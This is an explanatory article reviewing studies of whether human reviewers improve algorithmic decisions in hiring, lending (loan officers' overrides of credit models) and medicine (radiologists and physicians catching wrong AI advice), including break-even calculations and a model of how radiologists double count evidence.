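It is zero whenever h and f add up to 1. They do for a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and overturns no correct decisions, but also for one who flips a coin. A reviewer who ignores the algorithm and is right 80 percent of the time has an h of 80 percent and an f of 20 percent, and improves on the algorithm only if it is wrong more than 20 percent of the time.

High sensitivity is not always a bad sign either. The reviewer from the break-even example, with an h of 40 percent and an f of 5 percent, has a sensitivity of 55 percentage points. When the algorithm is wrong in 20 percent of cases, this reviewer reduces errors by a fifth, while the independent reviewer with 80 percent accuracy does not reduce them. The admissions experiment is good evidence that an arbitrary choice between two models affected the outcome for few applicants.

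### What counts as a good hire?

Employers can check only some of the results of their hiring decisions, and they can't see how rejected applicants would have performed, which is known as the selective labels problem. Cowgill's random interviews provided some of the missing results, but applicants who failed the interview had no results beyond it.

Tenure matters to firms that pay for weeks of training, but people also stay in a job because they have no better offer. Workers who stayed longer tended to produce more per hour, but the color ratings did not predict output. The test was good at identifying people who would stay, which is only part of being a good employee. Managers may also have been trying to fill jobs quickly. According to NBER, filling vacancies was their main duty, and a manager under pressure may hire a yellow applicant who can start right away. That choice could cost the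 firm money even if the manager correctly judged how long the applicant would stay.

Passing an interview is a still narrower measure, because it is another person's opinion. Cowgill's algorithm was trained to predict that opinion, which gave it an advantage over screeners who might have been looking for something else. If interviewers overrate confident talkers, an algorithm trained on their decisions will rate them highly too and appear accurate. Cowgill therefore also measured the new engineers' work on the job. Those chosen only by the algorithm added and deleted more lines of code per day, but a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer lines, and the measure leaves out most of what colleagues would value.

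Aka and colleagues have no data on job performance, and the careers that Avery and colleagues tracked mostly reflect other employers' decisions. Ali (2026), in *AI Integration in Hiring*, has registered a trial in which an AI tool assesses CVs before recruiters make the final review. Its outcomes include employee quality, so it should provide better evidence about the people who are hired, but it won't show how rejected applicants would have performed.

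## Do loan officers' overrides reduce losses?

Lenders find out whether their customers repay, which is a clearer result than most employers get from a hire. Loan officers are also more likely than resume screeners to have private information, which credit researchers call soft information. It comes mostly from conversations and personal dealings, and may include how credible a borrower's plans sound or whether a relative would help in a crisis. Hard information, such as income, debts and payment history, is easy to record in a database.

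According to *Managers versus Machines* (2022), a typical bank uses a scorecard to give each commercial loan a preliminary risk rating. A manager then reviews the company and may move the rating by several notches, based partly on qualitative judgments such as how well the company is run. A statistical model could still predict the managers' final ratings with over 95 percent accuracy. That accuracy doesn't show whether the managers were right, because the model was predicting their ratings rather than whether borrowers repaid.

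### Trade creditors with a slider

In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomized experiment on trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, which pools their payment records and uses a neural network to predict which customers will pay on time. For each customer, a supplier sees a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. Many suppliers required staff to file this recommendation when approving credit, and limited how far they could depart from it.

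In late November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider that started at the recommended credit line and told them to move it if they had private information about the customer. The new figure appeared in the official credit report, which made it easier to override the recommendation under the supplier's own rules. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment. The data cover close to 500,000 customers.

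Even before the slider was introduced, actual lending differed from the recommendation by 62 percent on average. These deviations then rose 18 percent more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Total lending did not detectably change. Suppliers made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and shifted credit toward customers with lower scores.

These riskier-looking portfolios performed better. The share of credit that became overdue fell 13 percent more in the slider group, and the chance of a debt going to a collection agency also fell more. Customers' scores at Experian, a separate credit bureau, improved by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

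The improvement came from very opaque borrowers, meaning private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no measurable difference for publicly traded companies or for private companies on social media. We would expect this pattern if the overrides contained soft information, because a supplier's own dealings with a customer add most when little else is known. Suppliers were also more likely to have written notes about customers whose recommendations they changed a lot. In one note, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

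Overrides made payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers. The suppliers may have knowingly accepted late payment to win sales, which would not be a prediction mistake. Orders did rise 68 percent more in the slider group, but that figure relies partly on customers' projections and is hard to reconcile with unchanged total lending, since each sale on credit creates a loan. Aims other than sales can also conflict with a lender's model. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers overrode profit-maximizing advice more often after learning that it penalized non-White or female borrowers.

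The main weakness of the slider experiment is its two-month follow-up. Most of the "defaults" were late payments, which may not become losses. Credit2B did not save the slider positions, so the researchers had to infer overrides from the amounts lent. They did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which makes the result for opaque borrowers less certain than the overall one. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The control group could still depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and has no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

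### Microloans and contradictory reasons

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, compared human evaluators with the algorithm alone in a two-stage field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had about applicants and whether the algorithm's predictions came with explanations. Neither extra information nor explanations helped on their own, but evaluators given both achieved a significantly lower default rate than the algorithm.

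Lu and Zhang attribute this to rethinking. When an explanation drew evaluators' attention to one feature of a case, they connected it with others that had been overlooked, some of which exposed a mistake. Suppose the machine marks an applicant down for irregular income. The explanation might lead an evaluator to recheck the file and notice that the applicant sells farm supplies, so income peaks in spring. Without the explanation, the evaluator has no particular reason to look, and a thin file wouldn't include that detail. Rethinking also narrowed gender gaps in the decisions.

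Zhang and Lu ran another field experiment with Hongchang Wang, which also varied the amount of information and whether the algorithm's reasons were disclosed. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports that evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, a result called complementarity. The gain varied in size across the four conditions.

In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of corrections. Evaluators did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons were inconsistent. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting someone while listing a steady salary and years of punctual repayment among its main reasons. Seeing the reasons made evaluators' overrides more accurate but not much more frequent.

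Excessive disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applications. Evaluators override the 30 recommendations with the most obvious inconsistencies and are right about 20, which reduces the errors to 90. They then override another 100 on weaker grounds and are right about 25. This removes 25 errors but adds 75, so the total rises to 140. Wang and colleagues also found that evaluators who assessed applicants differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but assessing applicants differently did not in itself improve the results.

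According to ASU News, the corrections mainly helped qualified applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted. Review therefore did more to create good loans than to prevent bad ones. Because of selective labels, this finding depends on how well the experiment determined the outcomes of rejected applicants. The two microloan studies also share researchers and a similar setting, so the second confirms the first less strongly than an independent study would.

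### Twenty-four officers at a Chinese lender

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company in Zhejiang Province whose loan officers made lending decisions alone until 2020, when an algorithm replaced them. In mid-2023, the company brought officers back to review the algorithm's recommendations. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so it could no longer charge enough to offset high risks, and it was competing for a broader range of small businesses.

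The algorithm uses over 20,000 variables to recommend approval or rejection, along with an amount, interest rate and term. The company then randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the customer officer who prepared the file. The loan officer can change any part of the recommendation but must explain the reasons in writing.

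The researchers analyzed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the algorithm recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2 percent interest for 17 months, and officers approved 161,846 yuan at 14.5 percent for 25 months. In 61 percent of the loans, the officer had overridden a recommendation to reject. Estimated profit averaged 13,153 yuan under the officers' decisions and 12,109 under the algorithm's, but officers reduced the estimated profit on about 43 percent of the loans.

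The following table shows how the officers' estimated contribution differed between loans with and without certain features.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution, per 100 yuan lent |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.5 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.4 |
| Officer writes a long comment | 25% | +0.4 |
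| Officer discusses the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.2 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.0 |
| Officer is behind on approvals | 41% | −0.7 |
| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −0.6 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.5 |
| Officer requests documents the algorithm has already processed | 18% | −0.5 |
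| Approval falls close to a public holiday | 5% | −0.4 |
| Approval falls in the busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.2 |

The first five features indicate soft information, and all five were associated with a larger contribution. The next three indicate agency problems, which arise when employees' interests differ from their employer's. Officers may favor a borrower from their home area, for instance by charging less interest. A large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time, and officers who had fallen behind may have approved doubtful loans to catch up. In remote areas, loan officers found it harder to check on the customer officers, who prepared the applications and might misrepresent them.

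Chen and colleagues interpret the last four features as signs of algorithm aversion and mental fatigue. The evidence for fatigue is plausible but indirect, since busy hours may also leave officers less time per case. The measures of aversion are weaker, because a borrower's other loans don't reveal the officer's attitude, and an officer who asks to see a bank statement again may have good reason to doubt it. One officer did express aversion openly, claiming that ten years of experience gave better judgment than the model.

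On July 1, 2024, the company began weighing the default rate of an officer's past loans equally with the number of approvals in performance reviews. In the second half of the year, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains than before, and the losses linked to hometown ties and remote areas shrank. But those linked to peer pressure, fatigue and the supposed signs of algorithm aversion grew. Officers who are accountable for defaults may trust their own judgment more and tire sooner. The company also separated its loan approval and sales departments around the same time, so the new reviews may not explain all of these changes.

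### A profit that nobody earned

The officers' profit in this study comes from actual payments, but the algorithm's profit is an estimate of what the company would have earned by following its advice. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the algorithm recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that with half the credit line, the borrower would have drawn half as much. The algorithm's estimated profit is then 3,491 yuan, so the officer appears to have added 2,442.

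But the borrower drew no more than the algorithm would have allowed. If the borrower had drawn the same 100,000 yuan at the algorithm's higher rate, the profit would have been about 6,980 yuan, and the officer's override would have cost the company about 1,050 yuan. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption of equal borrowing unrealistic because borrowers with larger credit lines do borrow more. When they applied it across the sample, the results were much weaker. All three signs of agency problems still mattered, but only two of the five signs of soft information and one of the four signs of aversion or fatigue did.

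The calculation also assumes that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under the algorithm's terms. Liu, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. Suppose an officer doubles a recommended loan and the borrower defaults because they can't repay the larger debt. The calculation assumes that the smaller loan would have failed too. It therefore counts the increase in the loss but not the officer's role in causing the default, which makes the worst overrides look less harmful than they were. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis without loans that defaulted, and most results held. This check doesn't answer the objection, because it removes the cases in question.

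The treatment of overridden rejections is similarly generous. The researchers assume that the company would otherwise have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, but they apply the actual borrower's repayment pattern to that hypothetical loan. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the algorithm was right to reject the borrower. The average gain of about 1,000 yuan also does not establish that officers judged risk better than the algorithm, because much of it comes from lending more. Profit was about 8 percent of the credit that officers approved, compared with 9.5 percent of the smaller amounts that the algorithm recommended. The study measures profit and provides little evidence about losses, because the company recovers the principal of nearly every loan, partly by contacting defaulters' relatives and by suing.

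Finally, the sample contains only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping data on rejected applicants. The company told the researchers officers rarely reject someone whom the algorithm approves. Liu would like to see how often they do. If officers approve doubtful applicants only after hearing something favorable, the benefit of soft information will look larger among approved loans than it is across all applications. The estimated harm from hometown ties and pressure to approve is less affected and may even be too low.

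### Does verification add judgment or facts?

LendingClub, an American platform that matched borrowers with investors, set interest rates by algorithm and had staff verify some applications, including a randomly selected group. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, using data from 2007 to 2020. Verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's rate.

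A higher rate could itself cause defaults by making a loan harder to repay. To test whether reviewers had predicted defaults or caused them, the researchers used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding, which affected interest rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They concluded that reviewers had mostly identified risk that was already there. Even when reviewers correctly identified risk, they may have raised some rates too much out of caution, for example because they expected more blame for a default than for an overpriced loan.

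Woo and colleagues argue that the reviewers saw the same information as the algorithm and processed it differently. This is doubtful, because verification can give reviewers new information. An article from Harvard describes LendingClub staff contacting human resources departments to confirm that applicants had the jobs they claimed. A reviewer who learns that an employer has never heard of the applicant has a fact that was not in the algorithm's data, and would need no special skill to see what it means.

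Verification also removes people from the sample. Harvard reports, citing a 2010 case study, that half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification did not get through it. Those who remained may differ from unverified borrowers in ways their recorded profiles don't show. The study is good evidence that a process involving people can improve on an algorithm's credit pricing. But a lender deciding what to pay for needs to know whether the benefit comes from experienced judgment or from phone calls that a clerk, or perhaps now another AI system, could make.

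### When the machine decides alone

In car lending, human underwriters did worse than a machine. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of the ten largest American auto lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The company randomly sent about 2 million loan applications from 4,000 dealerships either to the machine or to human underwriters, who had guidelines for pricing different risks. About 140,000 became loans. The machine's loans were 10.2 percent more profitable than the underwriters' loans, carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, and were 6.8 percent less likely to default.

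Some of the gap came from incentives. The lender required a special exception and a higher rate when a loan exceeded 125 percent of the car's value. Human underwriters tended to approve risky borrowers just below that limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the humans' loans. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on loan performance. So an underwriter could gain from a deal that was bad for the lender.

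The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human and machine underwriting performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that human performance fell sharply on riskier and more complex ones. Complex applications may have overwhelmed the underwriters. Indarte suggests that complex loans may also be easier to manipulate, in which case the pattern would be further evidence of poor incentives. Indarte points out that without data on rejected applicants, outsiders cannot fully check that the two groups of applications were comparable.

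*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) examines how well loan officers use the information they have, rather than the effect of overrides. The data cover more than 30,000 small-business loans from a Chinese lender that had no algorithm between 2011 and 2015. The lender charged nearly everyone the same interest rate, so the officers' main decision was how much to lend. They worked from headquarters with the borrower's file and could telephone for more information. Liu trained a model on part of the data to predict repayment, then simulated giving larger loans to borrowers with lower predicted risk. In the rest of the data, this raised the lender's simulated profit by at least 38 percent.

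The model found 147 useful variables, while individual officers relied on 25 to 56. Officers also cut loans by more than the risk justified when borrowers had striking figures, such as a large drop in an account. These figures were a warning sign, since 28 percent of borrowers who defaulted had them, compared with 16 percent of those who repaid.

Yet Liu also found that the officers knew something useful. For each officer, Liu built a second model that imitated the officer's decisions from the file alone. The part of the decisions that this model couldn't explain presumably reflected soft information, mistakes or chance, and it strongly predicted how the loans turned out. It may include some hard information that the model didn't capture, but it can't have been mostly noise. Striking figures also helped by prompting officers to seek more soft information, for instance by calling to ask why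 the cash flow had jumped.

### Against the machine or alongside it

Liu's two findings show why comparing a machine's decisions with loan officers' decisions cannot settle whether officers should review the machine's recommendations. The machine does better than officers if their mistakes with hard information outweigh the benefit of their soft information. When officers review a recommendation, the machine has already processed the hard information, so their review helps if the soft information they add outweighs the noise and bias they add.

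Both can be true of the same officers. If prediction error is measured as a variance, errors from independent sources add up. Suppose unforeseeable events contribute 80 units of error and ignoring soft information adds 5, while officers working alone add 15 by misreading the file and 3 through noise.

| Who predicts | Sources of error | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80 + 15 + 3 | 98 |
| Machine alone | 80 + 5 | 85 |
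| Officer who adjusts the machine's prediction only for soft information | 80 + 3 | 83 |

The machine does much better than the officer alone, but the two together do better still. If the officer's noise rises from 3 to 8, the combined total becomes 88, and the lender would do better without the review. The third row also assumes that officers keep the machine's assessment of the file. If they substitute their own, some of the 15 units return.

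The car-loan experiment therefore does not show what would have happened if underwriters could see and change the machine's decision. They might have used it to avoid mistakes on complex files, but the $41 commission would still have tempted them to override it whenever a lower rate could win the deal. The car lender may also have had less soft information to gain. Indarte asks whether algorithms would do as well in small-business lending, where soft information matters more, and the slider and microloan experiments suggest that some overrides are useful in that setting.

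A lender might be able to keep the soft information while limiting the opportunity for favoritism by feeding officers' comments into its credit model and using the model to weight them. Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort such comments into topics, including family support and business prospects. Officers would still interview borrowers, but an officer who wanted to help a friend from home would have to put a false statement in writing.

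## Do clinicians notice when diagnostic AI is wrong?

Researchers studying lending had to estimate what would have happened if loan officers had followed the algorithm. In medicine, researchers can avoid this by planting errors in the AI's advice and testing whether working clinicians catch them.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how strongly an image suggests cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

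When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent for the least experienced, 24.8 percent for the moderately experienced and 45.5 percent for the most experienced, who had reached 82.3 percent with correct suggestions. These lower figures are the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists corrected. The least experienced group corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they overturned right ones. They may have doubted more wrong suggestions than they corrected, since someone can reject one wrong category and choose another wrong one.

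The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the errors began, which gave them a reason to trust the system and to want strong evidence before overruling it. That trust lowers the catch rate. The same may happen in clinics, where a doctor who has used a reliable system for months has even more reason to trust it. But almost a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong, which probably reduced the radiologists' trust and raised the catch rate. The catch rate in a clinic could therefore be higher or lower than in the experiment.

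The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging notes another limitation, that nobody read the mammograms without AI. The 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read than the others. If the most experienced radiologists would have rated only 60 percent of those 12 correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points, not 37.

Clinicians may find it especially hard to catch cancers that the AI misses. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an eye-tracking study found that radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer. The radiologists also looked at the cancer less often and for less time.

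These experiments show what happens when the AI is wrong, but not whether AI makes screening worse overall. The best evidence on that question is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers found between screenings did not become more common. Radiologists may have missed many of the AI's errors in this trial too, but if so, the AI's help with other cases outweighed those misses.

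### Bone X-rays and unsafe doses

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used an algorithm's own errors rather than planted ones. The algorithm had performed well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of 21 examinations from an Australian hospital. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each judged three examinations of a hand or arm as normal or abnormal, first without help, then with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the algorithm, and finally with its diagnosis and stated confidence.

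When the algorithm was right, its advice raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, from 49.2 to 62.6 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points, from 62.3 to 57.5 percent. Because the diagnosis was yes or no, every correct answer in the second case meant rejecting the algorithm's advice, so participants caught 57.5 percent of its errors. In most of these cases, they had probably already reached the right answer and kept it.

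Before seeing any advice, participants did better on the examinations the algorithm got wrong than on those it got right. People and the algorithm therefore tended to fail on different images, which is ideal for review. Qualified radiographers and the algorithm were each right 57 percent of the time alone, and the radiographers were right 65 percent of the time with the algorithm's help. This is complementarity, but the result rests on only about 100 final decisions, and over 40 percent of participants viewed the images on a phone. Students were right 54 percent of the time with help, slightly less often than the algorithm alone.

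*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested advice about treatment. In a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse, 38 intensive care physicians each assessed six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the doses recommended by a fictitious AI system. The recommendations were unsafe in two of the cases. The researchers then asked the physicians whether they would stop the system if it were about to give the recommended doses automatically.

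Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92 percent for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where the physician only asked for a second opinion. The 29 percent excludes such cases, so it is not comparable with the 92 percent.

This catch rate is much higher than in the mammogram experiment, probably because an extreme dose is easier to notice than an unmarked tumor. The researchers defined unsafe advice as extreme overdosing or underdosing, which they acknowledge may have inflated the result. Physicians had also just chosen their own doses, so an extreme recommendation stood out. They looked at the AI screen 37 percent more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart.

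The following table applies the break-even formula to the three experiments, counting all errors as equally harmful.

| Reviewers | Wrong advice caught (h) | Correct advice overturned (f) | Break-even error rate | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | 20% | 51% | 30% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 25% | 19% | 43% | 30% |
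| Most experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% | 30% |
| Student radiographers (Rainey and colleagues) | 49% | 43% | 46% | 43% |
| Qualified radiographers | 64% | 35% | 35% | 43% |
| Intensive care physicians (Festor and colleagues) | 83% | 29% | 26% | 33% |

Three of the six groups made fewer errors than the AI they reviewed, but only because the AI was wrong so often. If the AI were wrong in 10 percent of cases, every group would add more errors than it removed unless it became less willing to overrule correct advice.

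Weighting the two kinds of mistake equally is unrealistic for the intensive care physicians. An unsafe dose can kill, while a physician who stops a safe recommendation usually gives a different reasonable dose. If stopping unsafe advice prevents ten times as much harm as stopping safe advice causes, the physicians' break-even rate drops from 26 to about 3 percent, so their review could be worthwhile even for a fairly accurate system.

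### Does experience help?

The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, though the two groups were almost equally accurate when the AI was right. Experience may have made them less willing to defer to the AI, or better at reading difficult mammograms. The results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Rainey and colleagues did measure unaided accuracy, and found that wrong advice reduced it by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Students also said more often that the algorithm's diagnosis had changed their minds (33 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for radiographers). But the samples were small, and the overall difference in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education,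 also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output.

In intensive care, physicians with less than five years' experience stopped 79 percent of unsafe recommendations, compared with 83 percent for their seniors, again a difference that could be chance. Juniors were more clearly different in how often they asked for a second opinion, at 70 percent of the time compared with 28 percent for seniors. If every such request had led to the right decision, juniors would have avoided 94 percent of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91 percent. Having a senior colleague available can therefore compensate for inexperience, but a junior doctor alone on a night shift lacks that protection. The nurse talked only two physicians into accepting unsafe advice, and both were juniors.

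### Advice from a language model

A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether this misleads doctors. Their randomized trial compared physicians whose model advice contained errors with physicians whose advice was error-free. All had been trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Sánchez reports that the wrong advice still misled physicians.

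Both groups had access to a model, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with perfect advice. It does not show whether they would have done better without a model. The difference between the groups is also not a catch rate, because some physicians who gave a wrong diagnosis after bad advice might have given it anyway.

Physicians also accept good advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four multiple-choice questions, received advice from GPT-4 (a language model released in 2023), and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent among those who saw the man and from 63 to 80 percent among those who saw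 the woman.

The researchers planted no errors, so these gains show that physicians will change their minds but not that they can tell when they should. GPT-4 also had an advantage with the heart tracing, because it received a written summary that named a subtle abnormality, while physicians had to read the tracing themselves.

On the first question, only 12 percent of physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62 percent chose a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department during the study, but when the researchers repeated the question in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. If it had done so during the study, the result could have been different, because GPT-4 would have confirmed most physicians' mistake and given them little reason to reconsider.

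An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared physicians who could consult GPT-4 with others who had only conventional resources. According to Sánchez, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Physicians may have benefited so little from the model because they asked it poor questions or rejected good answers, but the scores do not show which.

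### 227 radiologists and a chest X-ray algorithm

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation of why good advice can fail to help. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories, abnormal cloudiness in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

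The experiment varied what radiologists saw alongside each X-ray: the patient's clinical history, an AI system's probabilities, both or neither. The system had been trained on about 224,000 X-rays but did not use clinical histories, so the histories gave radiologists information the system lacked. The radiologists knew this and had seen 50 examples of the system's output before they began.

Most radiologists read different patients' cases under each of the four conditions. To find out how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient, the researchers had 33 radiologists read every case under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another 35 read each case first without the AI and then with it.

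Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients who already look ill, so follow-up results are missing for many other patients (a selective labels problem). The researchers therefore used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. This could count the AI as wrong when the experts were the ones mistaken, but the main results held under several other definitions of the correct answer.

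Given one patient with a condition and one without, the AI assigned the higher probability to the patient with the condition 85 percent of the time. It outperformed 78 percent of the radiologists on this measure. An ideal combination of the AI and a typical radiologist would have reached 88 percent. Clinical history brought the radiologists' answers 4 percent closer to the experts' diagnosis, so it contained useful information.

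Seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it moved their answers 18 percent closer to the AI's. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced accuracy among those who had confidently, and often correctly, ruled out a condition. About 48 percent of radiologists improved with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. The advantage of experienced readers in the mammogram study may therefore not extend to an algorithm's natural errors.

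### Counting the same evidence twice

More information should not make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, whatever the AI's score. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they revised their opinions:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds).

"Own odds" are the odds of the condition that the radiologist gives before seeing the AI's score. "AI evidence" is how often the AI gives that score to patients with the condition, divided by how often it gives that score to patients without it. For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1. An ideal reasoner also calculates the ratio only among patients the radiologist sees as similar, because the AI and the radiologist have both seen the X-ray.

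The best-fitting version had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own opinion. In this version, they also calculated the ratio as if the AI's score were independent of what they had already seen.

Suppose that 10 percent of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability at 50 percent, and the AI then puts it at 30 percent. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, it counts in favor of pneumonia, because 30 percent is higher than the usual 10. Odds of 30 to 70 are 3.9 times as high as odds of 10 to 90, so the radiologist multiplies their own odds of 1 to 1 by 3.9 and arrives at 79 percent.

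But the AI's score already takes the same shadow into account. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to the radiologist have pneumonia. The AI gives a score of 30 percent to 10 of the patients with pneumonia and 20 of those without it, and gives most of the other patients with pneumonia a higher score. Of the 30 patients who score 30 percent, 10 have pneumonia, so the score should lower the radiologist's estimate from 50 to 33 percent. The radiologist raised it instead, because they counted the shadow twice.

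In this example, underweighting the AI reduces the error from double counting. With a b of 0.26, the radiologist multiplies the odds by 1.4 instead of 3.9 and ends at 59 percent. Urging radiologists to trust the AI more, without correcting the double counting, would make the error larger. A radiologist who underweighted the AI but did not double count would move from 50 to 46 percent, which is in the right direction but not far enough.

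The data show the same pattern. In the 22.5 percent of readings where double counting should have pushed the radiologist in the wrong direction, seeing the AI's probability moved answers about 4 percentage points further from the experts' diagnosis. In the 25 percent where double counting should still have left the radiologist better off, answers moved 9.5 points closer. In the rest, where it could have led radiologists to overreact, answers moved about 3 points further away. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel out, so average accuracy did not rise.

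Radiologists lowered their estimates, and became more accurate, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. This counts against another possibility that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that radiologists only revise their estimates upward, perhaps because they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis. The model describes how radiologists revised their estimates but doesn't explain why. They may reason badly about probability, or reason well from a mistaken idea of what information the AI uses.

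### Splitting the cases

If radiologists combine their own judgment with the AI's so poorly, it may be better to let either the radiologist or the AI decide each case alone. The hospital can choose between them based on the AI's confidence, which is available before a radiologist opens the file. In the following hypothetical example, the AI is confident about 60 of 100 X-rays and uncertain about 40.

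| Who decides | Errors when the AI is confident (60 cases) | Errors when the AI is uncertain (40 cases) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Radiologist alone | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Radiologist who sees the AI's score | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| AI for confident cases, radiologist alone for the rest | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The AI's score helps the radiologist when the AI is confident, though the radiologist still overrules too many correct answers, and misleads the radiologist when the AI is uncertain. Letting the AI decide the confident cases and the radiologist decide the uncertain ones without seeing the score avoids both problems, but then nobody catches the two errors the AI makes when it is confident.

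Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental data to calculate the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per case. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rises, radiologists should handle more cases, up to 51 percent, and should decide most of these without seeing the AI's score. Radiologists also took about 4 percent longer when they saw the score. If they combined the information correctly, many more patients would benefit from a radiologist and the AI working together, so training that corrected the double counting could reverse the recommendation.

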